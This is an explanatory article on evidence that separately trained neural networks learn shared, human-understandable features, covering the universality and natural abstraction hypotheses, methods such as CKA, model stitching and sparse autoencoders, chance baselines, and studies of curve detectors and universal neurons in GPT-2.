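# Empirical evidence for shared human-understandable concepts across neural networks

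## What does it mean for two networks to share a concept that people understand?

A neural network is a program that learns its behaviour from examples rather than from written rules, and nobody decides in advance what its inner parts will do. Yet networks trained by different people for different purposes often contain similar parts. For instance, many image classifiers have units that respond to curved lines. Researchers have compared the insides of separately trained networks for more than a decade to learn how similar they are and whether the recurring parts match concepts that people already have.

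"Sharing a concept" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for another. One example is enough to show the differences. Two image networks, A and B, both correctly label photographs of dogs.

### Inside the two networks

Each network consists of layers of neurons. A neuron takes the numbers coming out of the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the total. A common choice is the ReLU, which turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The function's output is the neuron's activation. Training adjusts the weights, which start at random values determined by a number called the seed. If A and B differ only in seed, they have the same design and learned from the same photographs.

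When a network processes a photograph, the activations in one layer form that layer's representation of it, which is a point in a space with one axis per neuron. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "curve" or "dog head". It usually corresponds to a direction in that space, meaning a weighted combination of neurons, and sometimes to a single neuron. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe a neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier from Google, that responds to dog heads whichever way they face. They also traced the circuit behind it. A circuit is a set of features and the weights that connect them. Over three layers, one pathway handles heads facing left and a mirrored pathway handles heads facing right. Each pathway inhibits the other, and a later neuron responds to both.

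Other neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. One in the same network responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues also found a clean car detector in one layer whose signal the next layer spread over neurons that mostly respond to dogs. They call this superposition, and suggest that it saves neurons and does little harm as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together. The superposition hypothesis holds that a layer stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that polysemantic neurons do not prove this hypothesis, because they can arise even when a layer has enough neurons for every feature. Whatever the cause, a single neuron may be the wrong thing to compare across networks, so much recent work first breaks activations up into cleaner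 directions.

### Four claims that are easy to run together

Two networks giving the same answers is only weak evidence that they work the same way inside. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) shows this with small networks that draw a picture by taking in each pixel's coordinates and returning its colour. Two of these networks can draw the same skull, but the symmetry of the face is visible in the internal representation of one, while the other, trained in the ordinary way, produces the two halves through separate but tangled pathways.

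So one has to look inside, and the weakest thing one might find there is that A and B hold the same information. Some limit on decoding has to come with this claim. The pixels of a photograph already contain everything that any layer will extract about dogs, so with an unlimited decoder the photograph itself would count as having the concept. Researchers therefore often allow only a linear map. Write A(x) and B(x) for the two representations of a photograph x. Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, call two networks weakly aligned if, for every x,

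B(x) = T·A(x) + a

where T is a fixed matrix that loses nothing of A, and a is a fixed vector.

Networks can pass that test without holding the information in the same units. Suppose A has one neuron with activation d for dogs and another with activation c for cars, while B has two neurons with activations (d + c)/√2 and (d − c)/√2. (This ignores the ReLU for now.) Adding B's two activations and dividing by √2 gives back d, so B has lost no information, and any two photographs are exactly as far apart in B as in A. B's activations are just A's with the axes rotated. But B has no dog neuron. Its first neuron responds to both dogs and cars, and its second has the same activation for a photograph with both as for one with neither. If dogs and cars vary independently and by the same amount, each of B's neurons correlates with "dog" at about 0.71, which someone comparing the networks hastily could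 easily mistake for a decent match.

In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four image networks that differed only in their random starting weights and reached nearly equal accuracy, between 58.65% and 58.84%. Groups of neurons in different networks represented much the same features, but the individual neurons within a group often had no exact match. Li and colleagues suggest that one network might use six neurons for human faces where another uses five, so pairing neurons one-to-one would match the sixth with an almost unrelated neuron.

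Language models show a similar mixture. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) matched the units of one model to the best single units of others, then repeated the matching after a random rotation, which scrambles every unit. The average correlation fell from 0.27 to 0.25. It fell in all 12 pairs of models, so individual units do carry something that recurs across models, but most of the correlation remained after the rotation.

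Whether two networks can be weakly aligned without their individual neurons matching depends on the task. Yamins and Nayebi prove that if two networks are weakly aligned at two successive layers, and the task needs the nonlinearity of every neuron in the earlier layer, then the neurons in that layer must match one to one, up to order and scale. Each ReLU puts a kink in the network's response where its neuron crosses zero. The kink shows up in the next layer and no linear map can remove it, so a rotated copy of the neurons would have kinks in the wrong places. If the task needs only some of the neurons to be nonlinear, the theorem still guarantees that a fraction of them match, equal to at least the smallest number of nonlinear units the task needs in that layer divided by the layer's width. For example, if a task needs 300 such units in a layer of 1,000, at least 30% of the neurons match.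 This exact result describes an ideal case. Trained networks are only roughly aligned, which a softer version of the theorem covers, and the language-model figures do not suggest that they come very close to the ideal.

Networks A and B may each have a dog-head neuron that responds to the same photographs but computes its response differently. Suppose A's neuron uses left and right pathways, as InceptionV1 does, while B's responds to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout. Olah and colleagues remark that InceptionV1 could have used this much cruder method. The two neurons agree on ordinary photographs, but if someone cuts up a picture of a dog and shuffles the pieces, B's neuron still responds and A's does not.

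Real cases of this kind are hard to establish, and the best-known one has been disputed. It concerns addition with remainders, as on a clock face, where 8 + 6 = 2. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) reported that small networks of similar design all place the numbers on a circle but then add them differently. The Clock algorithm adds the two angles, which gives another point on the circle, while the Pizza algorithm adds the two points as vectors, which gives a point inside the disc. For two years this stood as a counterexample to the idea that similar networks learn similar circuits. Then Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, re-examined the trained networks from that work. They studied whole groups of neurons together, whereas earlier work had interpreted neurons one by one. The supposed Clock network contained the same disc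 as the Pizza network, with two dimensions accounting for more than 99% of the variation in each. They conclude that the Clock algorithm is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in training.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found similar evidence in language models. It examined how Pythia models of different sizes copy a sequence of words. An automatic search returned structurally different circuits for common and rare words. Yet the connections found in most of those circuits recovered at least 99% of a full circuit's accuracy in all but the smallest model. Two circuit diagrams that look different may therefore describe the same mechanism.

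Finally, A and B could have the same unit, and compute it in the same way, without anyone being able to say what it is. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) showed that much of what image networks use may be features people can't recognize. They changed the pixels of a cat photograph, too slightly for a person to notice, until a trained network classified it as a dog, and then labelled it "dog". They did the same throughout the training set, so that the labels looked wrong to people, and trained a new network on the result. The new network did well on the original test photographs. The faint patterns must therefore be real evidence about dogs that a separately trained network can learn to use. Ilyas and colleagues did not trace circuits, so the experiment shows that networks can use features people don't recognize, but leaves open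 whether they compute them in the same way.

People can also recognise a concept that few networks share. In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) broke down the representations of 162 vision models into 50 dimensions each and asked people to label a sample. Among the dimensions that recurred least across models, raters could not make sense of 78%, but they did recognise the remaining fifth or so. Among the dimensions that recurred most, they could not make sense of just 4%. Shared concepts are therefore not always the recognisable ones, but at least in vision the two properties tend to go together.

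Recognition also has a weakness, because people can be wrong about what they recognise. Olah and colleagues give the example of a detector for fur texture and a detector for dog bodies, which respond to many of the same photographs. A person who looks only at those photographs may call both detectors "dog".

### Two hypotheses about why networks would agree

In interpretability research, the universality hypothesis is the claim that different networks trained on similar problems learn the same features, and perhaps the same circuits. Two such networks would share units and, in the stronger form of the hypothesis, computation. Olah and colleagues proposed it as speculation. They had found curve detectors and a few other low-level features in several families of image networks, and they called this evidence anecdotal.

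The natural abstraction hypothesis comes from John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The hypothesis starts from the physical world rather than the network. Most details of a physical system don't affect anything far away, because noise drowns them out. The information that does carry over a distance fits into a short summary. Wentworth claims that such summaries exist for most systems, that many kinds of mind learn to use roughly the same ones, and that human concepts are among them. The hypothesis doesn't require these minds to have the same circuits, since they could arrive at the same summary in quite different ways.

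The part of this that concerns agreement between minds contains four subclaims, and each could fail separately. A turning gear serves to illustrate them.

1. Different systems learn subsets of the same pool of abstractions. One may keep track of the gear's rotation speed and another of its temperature, but none keeps track of the jitter of one particular atom.
2. The pool is roughly discrete. Speed ω and temperature T belong to it, while arbitrary mixtures of the form ω^α·T^β do not.
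3. A general-purpose system can learn anything in the pool once it has a use for it. Someone who has never seen snow picks up the concept after a few encounters.
4. Humans and machine-learning models both belong to the class of systems for which all this holds.

The second subclaim, discreteness, is the most important and is easy to overlook. Two mixtures of ω and T with suitably different exponents determine both quantities, because taking logarithms gives two linear equations in two unknowns. A mind that thought in mixtures would therefore have the same information about the gear as an engineer but share no concepts with one. This is the same problem as the rotated dog detector, and of the subclaims, only discreteness rules it out. The third subclaim has a limit too, because some abstractions may be too big for a human brain. The fourth doesn't imply that people already use every abstraction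 in the pool, since a machine could have learned some that people haven't encountered.

### How different is "different"?

The two networks may differ only in random seed, or they may differ in size, architecture, training data, training objective, or modality, as when one handles images and the other text. One may even be a brain. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) lists reports of similar representations in all of these cases, but adds that the extent of the match with brains remains controversial.

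If two networks that differ only in random seed do not both learn a feature, that feature is not universal in any wider sense either. But a feature that both learn may still not be universal, because the networks saw the same photographs and had the same objective. A dog feature they share, for example, may come from the photographs or the objective and tell us little about dogs themselves.

The faint patterns in the cat photographs illustrate this. They are highly informative for networks trained on labelled images, like those Ilyas and colleagues used. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested the same patterns with methods that learn from unlabelled images, such as filling in masked regions, and found that the patterns were much less useful. They regard the patterns as shortcuts specific to one way of training. Comparing only networks trained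 on labelled images would have made the patterns look universal.

Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026) make this a general objection in *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*. *Umwelt* is a biologist's word for the part of the world that an animal can sense and act on. A bee sees ultraviolet but not red, and they think more brain capacity would not give it human representations. On their account, networks develop similar representations where their data, objectives and designs overlap, not because they are all approaching one best description of reality. A network that tells dog breeds apart and one that finds tumours detect different things in images, but that doesn't make either a worse model of the world. Bosch and colleagues allow that some representations may be common to all systems, but doubt that there are many or that they are the main reason for the agreement researchers observe.

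The theorem of Yamins and Nayebi does not answer this objection, because it is about two networks that solve the same hard task. It gives a reason to expect two dog classifiers to agree, but no reason to expect a dog classifier to agree with a tumour detector. Comparing closely related networks cannot show which account is right, because both predict that such networks will agree.

### What depends on the answer

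Whether features recur across networks most directly affects how researchers work out what a model represents. If features recur widely, researchers can identify one in a model and look for it in the next. Olah and colleagues imagine a periodic table of visual features. If features do not recur, researchers have to start over with each new model, and it would make sense to study only a few important models.

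The other consequence is for specifying an AI system's goals. People care about things like trees, animals and other people, and nobody can write goals about these in terms of atoms or pixels. If an AI system already has a feature that matches the human concept of "person", people can specify a goal about people partly by finding that feature and pointing to it. Shared information would not be enough for this, because a concept spread across thousands of units gives nothing definite to point to. A recognisable unit is better, but it must also match the concept in situations that nobody checked. For example, if a unit that appears to represent dogs actually detects fur texture, a rug would satisfy a goal that points to it.

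## How can the features of two networks be compared?

Nearly every comparison begins by running the same n inputs through both networks and recording the activations at one layer of each. This gives two tables, X for network A and Y for network B, with a row for each input and a column for each neuron. The formulas below assume that every column averages zero. A layer's neurons come in no particular order, so the fifth column of X need not correspond to the fifth column of Y, and some rearrangement is necessary before the tables can be compared. The methods differ mainly in how much rearrangement they allow. Allowing more makes agreement easier to find but less informative about individual features.

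### Pairing single neurons

The strictest method only reorders one network's neurons to match the other's. Li and colleagues used four image networks that differed only in random seed. They computed the correlation between every neuron in a layer of one network and every neuron in the same layer of another, then paired the neurons in two ways. Semi-matching pairs each neuron in the first network with the most correlated neuron in the second, even if several neurons share a partner. Matching gives each neuron a different partner and maximizes the total correlation. Where matching produces much lower correlations than semi-matching, the networks probably have different numbers of neurons for the same thing, as with the six face neurons and five face neurons mentioned earlier.

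Even with semi-matching, many neurons had no partner with a correlation above 0.5: 17% in the first layer, 37% in the second, 63% in the third, 92% in the fourth and 75% in the fifth. Correlation can miss nonlinear relationships, so Li and colleagues repeated the pairing with mutual information, which measures how much knowing one activation reduces uncertainty about the other, whether or not the relationship is linear. Seven of the eight best pairs in the first layer stayed the same.

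A high correlation shows that two neurons respond to mostly the same inputs in the dataset. They might still respond differently to other inputs or compute their responses in different ways. A low correlation is harder to interpret, because network B may lack the feature or spread it over several neurons.

### Linear maps and stitching

To tell these cases apart, one can try to predict each neuron in B from a weighted sum of neurons in A. Li and colleagues did this with a penalty that pushed most weights to zero. An average of 4.7 neurons was enough to predict one neuron in the other network in the first layer, and 2.5 in the second, with a modest loss of accuracy. So in those layers, small groups of neurons in one network correspond to small groups in the other. From the third layer on, the predictions were poor even without the penalty, and Li and colleagues could not tell whether the representations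 differed or the fitting had failed.

A linear map can also fit well simply because it has enough adjustable weights. If a layer has 1,000 neurons and the test uses 1,000 inputs, the map has 1,000 weights with which to match each predicted neuron's 1,000 values, so the fit is normally perfect whatever the two networks represent. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) prove a more general result in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. Once a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs, no score that is unchanged by invertible linear maps can distinguish one representation from another. A linear map therefore needs to be fitted on many more inputs than there are neurons, and tested on inputs that weren't used to fit it.

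Model stitching also uses a linear map, but tests whether B can use the mapped features. Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi introduced the method in 2015, and *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak, 2021) developed it further. The method connects the lower layers of A to the upper layers of B through one simple linear layer. Only this new layer is trained, so that the combined network does B's task as well as possible. The stitching penalty is the combined network's error minus B's own.

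Image networks that differed only in seed could be stitched at every layer with almost no penalty. When Bansal and colleagues stitched a network trained without labels to one trained with them, the penalty was at most 3%. To check that the new layer alone could not explain these results, they also stitched in an untrained network, and the penalty was high, especially at deep layers. Unlike a symmetric similarity score, stitching can also show that one representation is better than another. Lower layers from a network trained on 25,000 images improved a network trained on only 10,000, and layers from a wide network improved a narrow one, but layers from a narrow network did not improve a wide one.

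Bansal and colleagues took low penalties to mean that the networks have nearly equivalent representations. Later experiments make this hard to defend. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (*Model Stitching*, 2023) fed the outputs of late layers of small image networks into much earlier layers of others and still got high accuracy. They suspect that the stitch produces an input that leads to the right answer but differs from what the receiving layers normally get.

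Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, give the clearest demonstration that a successful stitch doesn't show that two networks share features. They trained one network to recognise handwritten digits by shape and another to classify patches of plain colour. Then they stitched the colour network into the digit network and trained the stitch on the colour patches. The digit network scored 99.0% on its own task, and the stitched network scored 100% on the colours at every layer they tried. Stitching also succeeded when they replaced the colour network with random noise clustered around ten arbitrary points. This is probably because the upper layers of a digit classifier sort whatever reaches them into ten classes, so a stitch trained on labels needs only to send each colour to a different class.

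Smith and colleagues also ran the standard version of the experiment, in which the stitch is trained on a task the receiving network has already seen. Colour and digit always went together in these images, and a network that relied on colour again passed as compatible with one that relied on shape. A low penalty therefore shows that B's upper layers can get the right answer from A's representation, but not that A and B represent the same features. As *Model Alignment Search* (2025) notes, a successful stitch can ignore variation that occurs naturally in B's own representations.

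Researchers have proposed stricter versions of stitching. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) compares training the stitch on the task with fitting it directly to B's activations, which ties the stitch to what B represents. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) argues for testing compatibility backward as well as forward. *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era* (2026) reports that large vision models with different data and objectives can be stitched reliably when the stitch is trained well, so a high penalty may only mean that the stitch was trained poorly.

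### Scores for whole representations

Other methods reduce the comparison to a single number instead of building a usable map. Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017) proposed one such method, SVCCA, which works in three steps.

1. For each network, find the directions along which activations vary most, and keep enough of them to account for 99% of the variance. The rest is mostly noise.
2. Find the direction in A and the direction in B whose activations correlate most strongly. Then find the next best pair, uncorrelated with the first, and continue until one network has no directions left.
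3. Average the correlations.

A high SVCCA score shows that the main directions of one layer can be recovered linearly from the other layer. It doesn't measure whether individual neurons match, because SVCCA treats a direction that lies along a neuron like any other. To check that the directions matter to the network, Raghu and colleagues restricted a layer of 512 neurons to the 25 best directions, without retraining, and accuracy hardly changed.

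SVCCA counts all the directions it keeps equally, however little they vary. Linear centred kernel alignment, or linear CKA, which Kornblith and colleagues proposed for comparing networks, gives more weight to directions with more variance:

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

Here ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of M. The numerator adds up the squared covariances between every neuron in A and every neuron in B, and the denominator scales the result to lie between 0 and 1. One can get the same number by making a table for each network of how similar every pair of inputs is, measured by the dot product of their activations, and then comparing the two tables. Rotating a representation or multiplying all of it by a constant leaves CKA unchanged, but stretching it in one direction changes CKA.

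Kornblith and colleagues tested the scores on ten image networks with the same design and different seeds. For each layer in one network, they looked for the most similar layer in another, which ought to be the one at the same depth. CKA picked that layer 99.3% of the time, linear regression 45.4%, and SVCCA at most 15.1%. (On Transformers, the design behind most language models, all the scores did reasonably well.)

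CKA's weighting by variance also causes problems. In the last layer before the output, Kornblith and colleagues found that the networks shared only about ten dimensions, which is the number of classes in the dataset. A high CKA there may show little more than that both networks separate the ten classes. CKA can also be misleadingly low. Bansal and colleagues point out that adding 1,000 columns of random numbers to a representation lowers its CKA with the original, although no information is lost. According to the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), moving a single input far enough away in one of two identical representations can bring their CKA close to zero. The survey also covers a benchmark of more than 20 similarity scores, none of which was consistently the best.

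A single outlier matters much less to mutual nearest neighbours, the measure that Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, used to compare image models with language models. For each input i, take the k inputs closest to it in A, call them N_A(i), and do the same in B. The score is the average overlap:

mKNN = average over i of |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

If the images come with captions, the image model can work on the images and the language model on the captions, since the formula only requires knowing which inputs correspond. A high score means that inputs close together in one model are mostly close together in the other. The score doesn't measure how close they are, as *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points out, so two models can rank neighbours alike and still have a low CKA.

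An input's nearest neighbours also depend on the collection it is compared with. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a photograph of a car. In a small collection, an image model and a language model may both pick the only other car. In a large one, the image model picks a car in the same pose, while the language model picks a caption about the same make. If the number of neighbours, k, is fixed, the test depends on finer similarities as the collection grows, so scores from collections of different sizes are not comparable.

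### Two examples where the scores disagree

The rotated network from the previous section shows how much the result of a comparison depends on the method. The two independent features, a and b, each have variance 1. Network A stores a and b, while B stores (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2. As before, no neuron in A has a correlation above 1/√2, or about 0.71, with any neuron in B.

For CKA, divide all the matrices by n, which cancels out in the formula. XᵀX and YᵀY then both become the 2 × 2 identity matrix, for which ‖M‖ is √2. The four entries of YᵀX are 1/√2 or −1/√2, so their squares add up to 2. Hence

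CKA = 2 / (√2 · √2) = 1

By one method the networks match poorly, and by the other they are identical.

CKA can also be below 1 when every neuron has a perfect match. Suppose a third network, C, has one neuron for a and one for b, like A, but the activations of its b neuron are ten times as large. Each neuron in A has a perfect match in C, but the numerator of CKA is 1² + 10² = 101 and the denominator is √2 · √(1² + 100²), or about 141.4, so CKA is about 0.71.

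| Method | A against B (rotated) | A against C (one neuron stretched) |
|---|---|---|
| Best single-neuron correlation | 0.71 | 1 |
| Share of variance a linear map predicts | 1 | 1 |
| Linear CKA | 1 | 0.71 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | 1 | below 1 |

Neuron correlations can help someone find the counterpart of A's dog neuron in another network, but a CKA of 1 can't. Someone who only wants to know whether a linear readout can access information about dogs can ignore both measures and fit the linear map.

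### Matching sparse autoencoders

Network B contains a and b, but they don't line up with its individual neurons. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network meant to find the directions they lie on. Researchers train one for a single layer of a language model roughly as follows.

1. They run a large amount of text through the model and record the layer's activations x for each token, which is a word or part of a word.
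2. An encoder turns x into a much longer list of numbers, f = ReLU(Wx + b). Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, used SAEs with 32,768 entries for a model whose layers have 512 dimensions.
3. A decoder tries to rebuild the activations from the list, x̂ = W′f. Each column of W′ is a direction in the model's activation space, and f specifies how much of each direction to add. The columns together form the dictionary.
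4. Training adjusts W, b and W′ to make a loss as small as possible. A common choice is

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · Σᵢ fᵢ

The squared term is the reconstruction error. The sum is a sparsity penalty, which pushes most entries of f to zero for any given token, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The columns of W′ have a fixed length, because otherwise training could shrink the penalty by making f tiny and W′ huge. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only the few largest entries of f.

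The penalty allows an SAE to undo the rotation. Suppose a token has feature a with strength 1 and no b, so that B's two activations are 0.71 and 0.71. A dictionary made of B's two neurons needs 0.71 of each to rebuild these activations, for a penalty of 1.41λ. A dictionary with a column pointing along (0.71, 0.71) needs only that column, with strength 1, for a penalty of λ. Both rebuild the activations exactly, so the loss is lower with a column for a.

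This works only if a and b rarely occur together. When both have strength 1, B's activations are 1.41 and 0. Separate columns for a and b then incur a penalty of 2λ, while a single column for the combination incurs 1.41λ. If the two features nearly always appear together, training may well produce a column for the combination and none for a or b. The dictionary therefore depends on the text and on λ as well as on the model.

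With an SAE for each model, researchers can pair dictionary columns much as Li and colleagues paired neurons. Lan and colleagues ran the same text through two models and paired each column in one dictionary with the column in the other whose activations correlated most with its own. Both models had to divide text into tokens in the same way so that activations could be compared token by token. They then removed pairs that responded mainly to punctuation, spaces or padding, pairs whose columns had no keyword in common among their five strongest tokens, and pairs in which several columns had the same partner.

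Lan and colleagues scored the remaining pairs by applying SVCCA to their decoder directions, and compared the result with random pairings of the same directions. Since they had chosen the pairs by activations, their choice did not guarantee a high score. But only about 10–30% of the pairs passed the filters, so the score describes a selected minority.

A high correlation between two dictionary columns shows that two models have directions that respond to the same tokens, even if no single neuron does. It doesn't show whether the models use those directions for anything. If a column has no match, the SAE may simply have missed the corresponding feature, since two SAEs trained on the same model don't find all the same features.

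### One dictionary for several models

Training a single dictionary on several models avoids the matching step. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) does this for vision models. The method encodes any one model's activations into a shared list of feature values, and each model has its own decoder that reconstructs its activations from that list. If the reconstructions are good on new images, then one model's activations are enough to predict much of the other models' activations, using fairly few features at a time.

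A crosscoder is similar, but its encoder takes in the activations of all the models at once. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced it at the AI company Anthropic, partly to find differences between models. Each entry i has a direction dᵢₘ in each model m, and the loss is

L = Σₘ ‖xₘ − x̂ₘ‖² + λ · Σᵢ fᵢ · Σₘ ‖dᵢₘ‖

The feature for entry i counts as shared if its directions in the two models have similar lengths, and as exclusive to one model if its direction in the other has a length close to zero.

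The penalty can distort this reading. If only one feature is active on an input, and model B represents that feature with strength c while the crosscoder rebuilds it with strength u, B's part of the loss is (c − u)² + λu. This is smallest at u = c − λ/2, or at u = 0 if c is less than λ/2. With λ = 0.4, a feature that B represents with strength 0.15 would get no direction in B and would look exclusive to A, although both models have it.

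The opposite error, in which different features look shared, is also possible. Suppose A has a feature for dogs, B has one for dog leads, and most of the photographs with a lead show a dog. A dictionary with limited room may use one entry for both. The entries that count as exclusive to one model can't simply be read as a list of differences between the models, either. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that such entries tend to be active on more inputs and to respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret.

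### How good a match does chance produce?

Any method that looks for the best partner among thousands will find something. Suppose a feature in A has nothing to do with any of m candidates in B. Over n inputs, its correlation with each candidate will be close to zero but not exactly zero, with a typical size of 1/√n. The largest of m independent draws from a normal distribution lies about √(2 ln m) standard deviations above the average. So the best of the m unrelated candidates has a correlation of roughly

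√(2 ln m / n)

For m = 30,000, 2 ln m is about 20.6, so the best match has a correlation of about 0.45 with 100 inputs and about 0.045 with 10,000. Every feature in A would have such a match, so two unrelated dictionaries compared on 100 inputs could have an average best correlation near 0.45.

Real baselines are higher than the formula gives, partly because SAE activations are sparse. Suppose every feature is active on just 10 of 10,000 tokens, always with the same strength. If two features are both active on one token, their correlation is about 0.1, and if they are both active on two, it is about 0.2. The probability of two shared tokens is only about 1 in 25,000, but among 30,000 candidates there will be about one such case on average. The best match by chance will therefore often be around 0.2, more than four times what the formula gives.

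Tokens from the same document are not independent. Lan and colleagues used about 30,000 tokens for their smallest models, but these came from 100 passages. If a feature responds to a passage's topic, it is active throughout some passages and inactive in the rest, so its effective sample size is closer to 100 than to 30,000. Unrelated features may also be active together because both respond to something trivial, such as the start of a passage.

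Whole-representation scores also have chance levels. For mutual nearest neighbours, the chance level is k/(n − 1), where k is the number of neighbours and n is the number of inputs, or about 0.01 with k = 10 and n = 1,024. For CKA it can be far higher. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that it grows with d/n, where d is the number of neurons. For two representations of pure noise with d neurons each, CKA is about d/(n + d), so two such layers of 1,000 neurons score about 0.5 on 1,000 inputs. Reporting only the best pair of layers raises chance scores further, and deeper models have more pairs to choose from.

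### What a sound test needs

A score therefore needs to be compared with a chance baseline from the same procedure, including every step that picks the best of several options. Gröger and colleagues shuffle the rows of one table, so that inputs no longer correspond, and rerun the whole analysis many times, including the choice of layers. For text, it makes sense to shuffle whole passages, because shuffling single tokens would break up the runs that raise chance correlations. An untrained network gives a baseline that is harder to beat, because it keeps any similarity that comes from the inputs alone. Lan and colleagues included a comparison of this kind, using SAEs trained on a randomised copy of one of their models.

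Researchers should also choose the pairs on one set of inputs and score them on another. An unrelated pair that scored 0.45 on the first 100 inputs will fall to within about 0.1 of zero on the next 100, while a real match will mostly keep its score. The test is stronger if the new inputs are of a different kind, like the rug that reveals a fur detector.

Correlations alone cannot show that a network uses a feature, so a sound test also needs an intervention. One can remove or strengthen a feature in A, do the same to its partner in B, and see whether the outputs change in the same way. If the dog features match, removing either should make its network worse at recognising dogs but not cars. Stitching is also an intervention, on a whole layer. It can go wrong, as with the colour patches, when the stitch is trained on the same outcome that is supposed to test it. The pairing or map should therefore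 be fixed before anyone looks at the effect on outputs.

Finally, a comparison should report the features that have no match. An average correlation of 0.8 across all features is stronger evidence of similarity than the same average across only the best-matched fifth. Li and colleagues reported the share of neurons without a partner in each layer, which is more informative than an average over the good pairs. The search for matches should also run in both directions, because a dictionary with 30,000 entries may contain a partner for every entry in a dictionary with 3,000, while most of its own entries have none.

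## Do separately trained networks learn the same neurons and circuits?

Individual neurons are the easiest parts to compare. In the first systematic comparison, Li and colleagues paired the first-layer neurons of two image networks that differed only in their random seed. Some neurons recurred almost exactly, with correlations near 1, while others had no close counterpart, with the worst pairs at about 0.3. Li and colleagues concluded that the networks share a core of features, and that each also learns rarer ones that another run may miss.

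Li and colleagues also sorted the first-layer neurons of both networks into clusters by repeatedly merging the neurons or clusters that best predicted each other. Most of the smallest clusters contained one neuron from each network. Some larger clusters contained four from each, and the two sets of four covered the same small range of patterns but divided it differently.

### Curve detectors in image networks

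Researchers who look only at correlations can mistake a fur detector for a dog detector. Olah and colleagues therefore proposed a stricter test in 2020, in which researchers work out what a feature is, show that many networks form that feature and not just a correlated one, and then show that the same pattern of weights produces it in each network.

Researchers have largely worked out what feature the curve detectors in InceptionV1 represent. Images generated to make these neurons respond strongly contained curves. When the researchers rotated a curve, the response of one detector faded while that of the detector for the next angle grew. The weights also fit this interpretation, since at every point along its preferred curve, a detector has positive weights from earlier detectors for curves in a similar direction and negative weights from those for the opposite direction. When the researchers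 set the weights of such a circuit by hand, it behaved much like the original.

Their evidence that the feature recurs was far weaker. They showed curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors from AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50, which are image classifiers with different designs. High-low frequency detectors respond to fine detail on one side and smooth texture on the other, and probably help find the edge of an object against a blurred background. They had also seen a couple of such features in networks trained to recognise places instead of objects. *Zoom In* reports curve detectors in every serious vision model that the researchers examined carefully, but not how many models that was or what share of the neurons in any of them recurred. Later articles in the same series, such as *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021), studied single features and circuits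 in more depth. But the researchers had picked features that they could explain, so the examples are weak evidence about a typical neuron. Olah and colleagues left open whether these features were typical or exceptional.

### Universal neurons in GPT-2

Counts for language models came four years later. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five copies of GPT-2 medium, a replication of an early OpenAI language model, that differed only in seed. They ran 100 million tokens of text through all five. For each neuron in one copy, they found the most correlated neuron in each of the other four, in any layer. They then repeated the search after randomly rotating each layer of the other copies, and calculated

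excess correlation = average over the four copies of (best correlation − best correlation after rotation)

A neuron counted as universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5. Only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) qualified. The share was 1.26% in Pythia-160M, a model from another family, and 4.16% in GPT-2 small.

This rule is strict. A neuron whose counterparts correlate with it at 0.8 still fails if the rotated layers reach 0.35, because the excess is only 0.45. Gurnee and colleagues say that no principled threshold exists, and the choice greatly changes how many neurons pass. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up on GPT-2 small, found that 2.4% of neurons passed a threshold of 0.6, 5.7% passed 0.5 and 11.3% passed 0.4. The claim that 1–5% of neurons are universal therefore depends on the cutoff. Even at 0.4, nearly nine in ten neurons had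 no counterpart that correlated with them clearly better than a random direction did.

The matches that do exist look real, because a neuron's best correlation varied little from one copy to another. The gap between its highest and lowest values across the four copies averaged 0.05 for all neurons and 0.11 for universal ones. A neuron with a close counterpart in one copy therefore usually has one in all of them, and the counterparts tend to lie at a similar depth. Nandan and colleagues followed five models through training and found that more than 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next. The share of universal neurons rose only from 4.7% to 5.7% between 100,000 and 300,000 training steps, so most of them had appeared by step 100,000.

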